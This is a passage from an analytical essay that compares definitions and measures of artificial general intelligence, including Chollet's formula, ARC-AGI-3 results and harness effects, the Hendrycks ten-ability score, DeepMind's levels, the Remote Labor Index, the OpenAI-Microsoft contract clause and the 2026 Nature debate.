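and the full measure averages this over the chosen tasks, weighted by how much we value each. Built-in knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already contains when it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, and a slow learner that needs to see the same thing again has it counted again. Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far the solution has to go beyond the simplest rule that fits the training examples. If the examples say "no" for −0.75 and "yes" for 0.15, the simplest rule is "yes for positive numbers". If the right answer for −0.1 turns out to be "yes", a learner that kept only the simplest rule will get it wrong.

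With invented numbers, three systems that all reach the same skill of 1 might compare as follows:

| System | Generalisation difficulty | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The pre-programmed system scores high on knowledge, and it also scores low on difficulty because it already contains most of the answer, so the task is hardly new to it.

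Chollet's definition shares some of the earlier one's problems. It also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and he acknowledges that the values of the tasks are subjective. He presents it as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. It has the practical advantage of suggesting how to build a test, using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen and that need little knowledge beyond what people are born with.

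### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's paper introduced such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The leading models now get 98.5% of these right, according to the *Results* list kept by ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve all of them. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished. A system's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so finding the answer by trying everything earns few points. OpenAI's *How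 two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different best scores for it on non-public games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

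The model was the same in both cases, but the harness was not. A harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, is the software around a model, which controls what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Each harness ran with several settings for how much the model reasons:

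| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost equally well at every setting. It therefore seems to have struggled in the Standard harness mostly because it lacked memory, which would also hinder a person, and not because it was unable to work out the games.

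The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score seems fairer for a comparison with people, since the human players kept their own thoughts from one move to the next. It is also closer to what users get, because OpenAI turns on both kinds of memory in its own products. A comparison between two models is fair only if both scores come from the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The like-for-like improvement is therefore from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

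Newer models have since scored at or near 100%. By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to Astra's score with its reasoning preserved, so these figures are probably not comparable with the 62.7% score. For some smaller models, the score on one test is a poor guide to the score on another. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, gets 96.5% on the original grid puzzles and 2.55% on the games.

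At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even a model that solved the games to need much more exploration than a person. The result bears directly on ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

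Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal. Someone who starts a business or looks after a sick parent has to cope with other people's changing plans and may never find out which decision was right. The score also differs from Chollet's definition because it counts only the actions a model takes within a game, whereas his formula also counts everything the model learned beforehand. Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The result is strong evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules quickly, but much weaker evidence that it learns efficiently overall.

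### Whether any intelligence is general

A more basic objection is that no system can be good at everything, so general intelligence doesn't exist. The "no free lunch" theorems seem to support this. They imply that any two methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. Suppose you see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. There are eight possible strings. If you always guess that the second digit will repeat, you are right for four of them, and if you always guess that it won't, you are right for the other four. Any other method is also right for exactly four, because each opening pair of digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

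The theorems assume equal weight, and Legg and Hutter point out that their measure doesn't. The assumption doesn't seem to fit the world either. Dropped cups fall today as they did yesterday, so a method that expects patterns to continue has an advantage. But a weaker version of the objection holds without the assumption. Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent there is some environment a computer could simulate that rewards what the agent does and punishes the alternative, so no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses cars as an example. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, but Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI at anything else.

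People have limits of this kind too. Chollet notes that we are good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, but worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. We can mentally rotate shapes in two dimensions and, less easily, in three, but not in four. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, imagines randomly rearranging the fibres of a person's optic nerve. All the information would still reach the brain, but the person could probably never learn to see with it. LeCun thinks our intelligence seems general to us only because we don't notice the problems we can't conceive of.

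All this counts against universal intelligence, meaning success at every possible problem, but not against a more modest kind. Chollet, who agrees that universal intelligence makes no sense as a goal, compares intelligence with physical fitness. No athlete could survive on the surface of Venus, yet some people are fitter than others across running, swimming and climbing, and human bodies can do much that our ancestors never needed to do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, likewise replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goertzel similarly holds that some intelligences can be more general than others, though none is totally general.

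Gopnik's version of the objection is harder to answer because it concerns ordinary human problems. She argues from the case of young children that exploring widely and planning carefully conflict. If so, a system can't maximize both, but it may have enough of each ability to cope with most situations. An adult who plans well can still learn a new card game, if less playfully than a child, and a group or a machine can explore at one stage and plan at another. Her argument does give us reason to expect uneven abilities and to distrust a single score that hides them.

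### Whether learning speed matters

Suppose two surgeons are equally good, but one took twice as long to train. A patient has no reason to prefer the quicker learner. Similarly, a machine that had slowly learned every skill people have would be extremely useful, and it seems odd to call it unintelligent just because it needed so much data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word.

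Chollet's best reply is that nobody can learn every skill in advance. New diseases appear, tools change and a patient may have unusual anatomy, so a surgeon who could only repeat what she had practised would eventually meet a case she couldn't handle. General problem-solving includes handling situations that nobody prepared the system for. Even a very large stock of skills isn't enough for that, because such situations usually require some learning on the spot.

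This reply supports only part of Chollet's definition. If two systems will cope equally well with everything new, but one needed ten times as much data to reach that level, Chollet's formula rates that one much lower. By the third definition they are equally intelligent, because they can reach the same goals in the same situations. The amount of data is still useful evidence, since a system that needed a great many examples may have memorised them and may fail in situations they don't cover. Once we have checked that it doesn't fail, how much data it needed matters much less.

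How long the new learning lasts may also matter less than it seems. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, but he still did well on intelligence tests and could reason about a problem in front of him. The loss did greatly reduce the range of goals he could reach. For example, he couldn't have held a job that required him to remember the previous week.

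### What problem-solving leaves out

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu thinks the whole approach misdescribes people, though in The Hinternet he first concedes a point. He had argued that AGI was impossible because no system could perform every intellectual task that people can, such as speaking Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia, or a private language that two lovers have made up. He now accepts that defenders of AGI mean a system that could *learn* to do such things, as a linguist who had never heard Karakalpak could. That is close to ARC Prize's definition, and he reasonably asks why people don't always define AGI that way.

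But he still denies that people mainly live by solving problems. He mentions small boys who say "bow" instead of "cow" to tease their mother. He argues that even when people perform intellectual tasks, they do so because they want fame or love, or to prove a cruel stepfather wrong. His example is Aaryan Shukla, a boy who won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers at speed and was full of nerves and joy, whereas a calculator can add the numbers without any motive.

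This is convincing as a description of human life and a good argument against judging people only by the tasks they perform, but it is less convincing as an argument about intelligence. A woman who sits with a dying friend may not be solving any problem, but we don't think of her as more or less intelligent for being there. A definition of intelligence can leave out love and ambition, just as a definition of strength can. Smith-Ruiu's example does show that Legg and Hutter's framework assumes, without much discussion, that rewards come from outside the agent. A system with no wishes of its own could meet the third definition if someone else gave it goals.

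## Definitions by human abilities and by paid work

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people, but most current definitions of AGI use people as the standard. Some compare a system with the mental abilities of an adult, and others with the paid work that people do. All of them include language, but it plays a much smaller role than in Turing's game.

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

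*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill at them. Its co-authors include Gary Marcus, who had rejected the claim that the models of 2023 were already AGI. The paper bases its list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped nearly all the major intelligence tests.

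Psychologists arrived at the theory by giving many people many different tests and checking which results rise and fall together. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be good at reading comprehension, but their vocabulary is a poorer guide to how well they rotate shapes in their head. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to infer from such patterns which abilities several tests have in common. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the theory has three layers. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, the middle has broad ones such as reasoning and short-term memory, and the top is general intelligence, or the "g factor". Goertzel liked that the term AGI echoed this name. One standard list has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six related to the body or the senses, such as smell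 and touch, and derived ten from the rest.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each 10% among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4% for finding hidden rules, 2% for deduction, 2% for working out what other people think, 1% for planning and 1% for adapting to feedback. One of their sample questions is whether Mary, who picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket, is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. Another, about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place, tests whether the system makes something up. The definition describes tasks rather than prescribing a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available and may reach different totals.

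| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

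GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, which make up only a tenth of the AGI score. Speech accounts for another 8 points, under auditory processing, and reading and writing quickly for 2 more, under speed, so about a fifth of the total tests language directly. Conversation is tested only as part of the 3 points for the system's voice. But most of the other questions are also asked in words, including the ones about Mary and Napoleon. A person with severe aphasia who can still reason would lose points throughout the test unless the graders found tasks that don't use words, as Kean and colleagues did.

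Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests include recalling the name of someone the system met the day before, summarising the end of a novel draft the user showed it the day before, and sticking to a format it learned that week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this lack to amnesia, because users have to explain everything again each time.

No later scores seem to be public. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original table in November. The 57% score describes a model more than a year old. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but without newer scores it is unclear how close the models of 2026 have come.

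### Whether the human list fits machines

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is about how people differ from one another. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. For example, a program may be able to answer bar exam questions but do little else. GPT-5's results look unlike any healthy person's, because it got full marks in mathematics but could not remember what happened the day before.

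Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies which found that many abilities of AI systems improve as the computing power used in training increases. This is some evidence of a common factor in machines, but we would expect the same result if larger networks simply get better at most things. It also doesn't establish whether the ten human groupings are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities.

The list can still serve as a checklist. If AGI means matching people, we need an inventory of what people can do, even if those abilities are related differently in machines. This is a good defence of the choice of abilities, but it doesn't justify using a short test that works on people as a sample of everything a machine can do. It also doesn't justify the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to favour breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out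 that the theory leaves graders to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight and combine the results, and what kind of memory to allow.

The choice about memory could change the result a great deal. Developers compensate for models' poor long-term memory by giving them very long context windows or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They say long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. Both objections are about performance, so they would no longer apply if a workaround performed well. Some people with poor memories rely on a diary, and we don't usually say that the diary gives a false impression of their abilities.

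A score of 100% also can't be necessary for general intelligence, because many generally intelligent people would fall short of it. A deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing. Helen Keller would have lost those and most of the visual points. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after his operation, would have scored close to zero for memory storage. A system with the full score would have a very strong claim to be AGI, but a lower score by itself is only weak evidence that a system isn't AGI.

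### When a good average hides a fatal gap

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can be misleading. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the scores for every ability.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, would rather change the arithmetic. An ordinary average lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another, whereas other kinds of average allow less of this. Fourati uses a family of them:

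M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p),

where the *s*'s are the scores for the *n* abilities and *p* sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For a system that scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, these three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 then drops from 58%, its total in an earlier version of the scores, to 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

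The lower figures depend on an arbitrary choice, though they look more realistic. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, whatever the other scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used a number a thousand times smaller, the mean would have been 8%. He also notes that GPT-5's best result on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's grid puzzles, was about 18%, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

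The method does show how much one gap can matter. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30 out of 100 would add only 3 points to the ordinary average but would lift the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. However, the geometric mean would penalise a zero for any other ability just as heavily, even though some gaps limit people more than others. Someone who can't remember last week can't run a month-long project, but being very bad with sounds doesn't rule out most jobs. How serious a gap is depends on which goals it puts out of reach, and a formula that treats all ten abilities alike doesn't take that into account.

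### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. Narrow systems handle a clearly limited set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The performance levels compare systems with people, mostly adults who have the relevant skill (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*).

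| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Ordinary software or machinery |
| 1: Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as half of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is a virtuoso narrow system in this scheme. The language models of about 2024 were "emerging AGI" because they would attempt almost anything but did most of it less well than a typical skilled adult. Morris and colleagues consider only what a system can do, not how. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they think physical abilities add to a system's generality but don't require them.

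Language has no set weight in the grid. It matters to the extent that non-physical tasks involve it, and many do. It is hard to decide what counts as "most" tasks because the grid doesn't come with a list of them. If we count writing letters, reports, speeches and advertisements as four tasks, a model that writes well passes four, but if we count them all as "writing", it passes one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two columns and propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The two dimensions are also less independent than they look. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. The same system can therefore be general at level 1 and narrow at level 4. This seems right, since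 an ordinary doctor who plays the piano badly and cooks tolerably is a generalist by everyday standards but a specialist by professional ones.

A second attempt also came from Google DeepMind, by a group that includes Shane Legg. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem-solving and social cognition, combine these. Language isn't one of the ten, but generation includes producing speech and text, along with moving and operating a computer.

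The list partly overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware, and suggest measuring it separately. Burnell and colleagues also differ in testing a system together with its built-in tools, although they admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. On their approach, a working external memory would count in a system's favour.

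Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on private tasks and giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each system would receive ten percentile scores, which would not be combined into a total. They have not yet scored any real system. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post on Google's blog, Burnell and Kelly (2026) report that good tests are particularly scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that Google announced a competition in March 2026 to build them.

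They describe a system that falls below the human median in any one faculty as having significant weaknesses, and one that beats the median in all ten as matching at least half of the sample. The second description is too modest. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person would have a one-in-two chance of beating the median in each, and only one person in 1,024 would do so in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half. Most adults therefore have significant cognitive weaknesses by this standard, and a machine with none would have more even abilities than most of the people it was meant to match.

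### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The wording has not changed since at least March 2019, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). A system meets this definition by doing jobs, so language matters only where a job requires it, as in Gubrud's 1997 definition. Translation, for example, requires much more language than bricklaying.

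The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours or the wages, or whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, a system that can't lift a patient or mend a pipe may not qualify as AGI, however intelligent it is. Unpaid work presumably doesn't count, so childcare would count only when someone is paid to do it.

The work that most people do also changes over time. Three centuries ago it was farm work in most countries, and machines now plough, sow and harvest far faster than people can. If someone had written OpenAI's definition in 1700, a fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters might have come close to meeting it. Narrow machines can together do most of the work of a particular period without general intelligence.

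Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, discuss the similar case of electronic calculators, which replaced people who did calculations for a living but could not do the jobs those people moved on to. Mazeika and colleagues expect a system that could do all of today's remote work, without having merely learned those particular jobs, to have many of the same general skills as people, and so to be able to take on new jobs as they appear. If that is right, success at paid work is good evidence of general problem-solving. But the system is general because it can take on new jobs, and the charter doesn't mention that ability.

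### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues built their test from past work they bought from freelancers, mostly through the website Upwork, and some examples from elsewhere. After checking these projects, they kept 240. Each consists of a client's brief, any files needed and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon to advertise a tree-care company. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

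An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must complete the project alone. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5, which had just scored 57% on the ten abilities, managed 1.7%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and others drew a house that looked different from each angle. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data. Graders agreed with one another 94% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly all the work plainly fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect the agreement rate to fall as the agents' work gets better.

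Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Part of the gain came from an improved set-up, which gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Two other models with a similar set-up but a smaller budget scored only 6.3% and 8.3%, so Fable 5 itself probably accounts for much of the difference. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

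How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at it. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as the human working time rose. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The ability scores are uneven in the same way, so it is risky to infer that a system that succeeds at one kind of job can do another.

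A rate of 41.3% is still short of "most", even within this set of projects. It also measures whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, while OpenAI's definition requires the system to outperform people. The result also depends on whether we count projects or their dollar value. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the same number of projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more.

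The index also leaves out a great deal of paid work, including physical jobs and those that require working in a team or dealing with the client, such as project management and tutoring. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at these jobs. Many of them depend on conversation, so language has less weight in the index than in the economy as a whole. An agent has to understand the brief, but it doesn't have to calm an angry customer or notice that a pupil is only pretending to follow. Not all of the omissions help the agents' scores, however. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded back-end programming, one of the things that models do best, because it was hard to grade on their website.

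### AGI as a contract term

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to raise money by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology date from that investment and were to lapse when OpenAI reached AGI. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague for the two companies to determine when that had happened.

Their 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit instead. Willison recounts from press reports that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion in total. This test is easier to apply than the charter's, but it has little to do with intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Two companies with identical models could also get different results if one faced more competition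 and had to charge less.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would also continue until the panel verified AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. A panel would have made it harder for OpenAI to end the arrangement whenever that suited it. The experts would still have needed a definition to apply, and in February 2026 the two companies announced that the contract's definition had not changed.

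Two months later the companies removed the need for one. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concluded from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had been removed.

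## The same systems under different definitions

OpenAI and Microsoft no longer need a definition of AGI, because they took the word out of their contract. But whether a machine counts as generally intelligent still depends heavily on the definition. The table below applies six standards to seven cases. A short conversation is five minutes of small talk with an ordinary person. A long one is several days of questions from specialists, who don't care whether the system seems human. "Most paid work" is the standard in OpenAI's charter.

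| | Short conversation | Long expert conversation | Thin expression | Thick expression | General problem-solving | Most paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's lookup table | Yes | Yes, until the table runs out | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Two signalling learners | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| ELIZA | Occasionally | No | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
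| GPT-4 | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | Partly | No |
| Leading model of late 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Disputed | Largely, at a keyboard | Not yet |
| Person with severe aphasia | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A chess engine does better than ELIZA under thin expression, although only ELIZA could chat. When an engine displays "+3", the player learns that White is ahead by about the value of three pawns. Players act on this information, which is why programmers include the display. ELIZA mostly returned the user's own words, so a user could learn hardly anything from it.

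Block's lookup table is hard to classify under general problem-solving. Legg and Hutter would count it, since they look only at results. But the third definition requires success in situations nobody prepared the system for, and Block's team prepared a reply to every message anyone could type. On that reading, the table solves no problems itself because the team had already solved them all. McDermott, who thinks a table compiled from a model of a mind could have mental states, might also object to the "No" under thick expression.

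I inferred the "Probably" for the models of late 2026 from exams, proofs and shorter tasks, not from days of questioning by specialists. I added "at a keyboard" to their problem-solving because the evidence comes from games, code and documents. These results are weak evidence of how well the models would solve physical problems, such as finding a leak behind a wall.

None of the systems in the table passes the test in the last column, and neither does the person with aphasia. A person without aphasia would fail it too, because no human being could outperform other people at most paid work. A heart surgeon, for example, usually can't fly an airliner or rewire a house. The charter compares one system with a whole workforce, so failing its test doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

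GPT-4 and the man with aphasia show most clearly how much the definition matters. GPT-4 had general intelligence in 2023 if that means being able to keep up a short conversation, but only some of it if it means general problem-solving. The man can manage his family's money but can't follow a sentence, so he has general intelligence only under the second definition.

### The case made in *Nature*

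The row for current models was the subject of a public argument in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, answered yes. The four of them work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Their argument, as Daily Nous quotes and summarises it, is roughly this:

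1. People are generally intelligent.
2. We judge that other people are intelligent from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
3. It is only fair to judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
4. The best LLMs do at least as well on this evidence as many people whose general intelligence nobody doubts.
5. So the best LLMs are generally intelligent.

They think that no single test settles the matter, but that evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several subjects, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February they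 judged that the leading models had reached the expert tier, which they considered enough because very few people make revolutionary discoveries.

Chen and colleagues also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of working, or abilities beyond the human range. No human is perfect, has mastered every subject or has superhuman abilities, so they are clearly right to reject those requirements. Requiring a human way of working would exclude only machines, and several critics of Chen and colleagues want to keep some version of that requirement.

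In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison between LLMs and people is lopsided. We formed the concept of intelligence from human minds, and we don't fully understand how they produce behaviour. But we know how LLMs work, because engineers designed them to predict text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism already explains what LLMs do, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent.

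But an explanation at one level rarely excludes an explanation at another. The movement of electrons explains everything a chess engine does, but it is also true, and much more useful to know, that the engine moved its rook to prevent mate. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour by the firing of brain cells, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. Knowing the training method also leaves much unexplained. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

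In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human tasks, but then call it "an anthropocentric bias" to include tasks that need a body. Chen and colleagues point out that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but it wouldn't be generally intelligent by their definition if it lacked human abilities such as motor control. Chen and colleagues could reasonably limit the definition to tasks that people can do at a keyboard, but their claim would then be narrower than the one in their title.

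Will Conner thought they had dismissed autonomy too quickly. They admit that LLMs don't form independent goals, but compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never did anything unasked. Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals when a situation calls for them. The objection is strongest for goals that serve another goal. If a system were looking after a house and the kitchen caught fire, it would be stupid to keep watering the plants because nobody had mentioned fire. A system that put the fire out would have the flexibility Conner wants, even though someone else had set its overall goal.

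Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* separates two questions that the *Nature* article conflates: what would count as intelligence in a machine (the criterion) and how we could find out whether a machine has it (the evidence). Chen and colleagues say much more about evidence, so their argument is stronger against someone who doubts that LLMs can do enough than against Maudlin, who thinks that what they do could never be enough.

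### What the proofs of autumn 2026 overtook

In the longest reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues have confused good test results with general intelligence, and have redefined AGI to make it easier to reach. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, including new ones, and that definitions based on economic work came later. This fairly describes what Legg and Goertzel wanted, but not the term's whole history, because Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industry and war.

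Their reasons for distrusting test results are better. They cite research on medical AI in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that still gives the right diagnosis without the scan can't have been relying on it. In another study, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, which is when judgement matters, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts.

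Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that LLMs struggled with long chains of reasoning and depended heavily on people to set up tasks, check answers and correct mistakes. LLMs had solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues did not think this changed their assessment. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the models had mostly searched quickly through existing techniques and recombined them. They also pointed out that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

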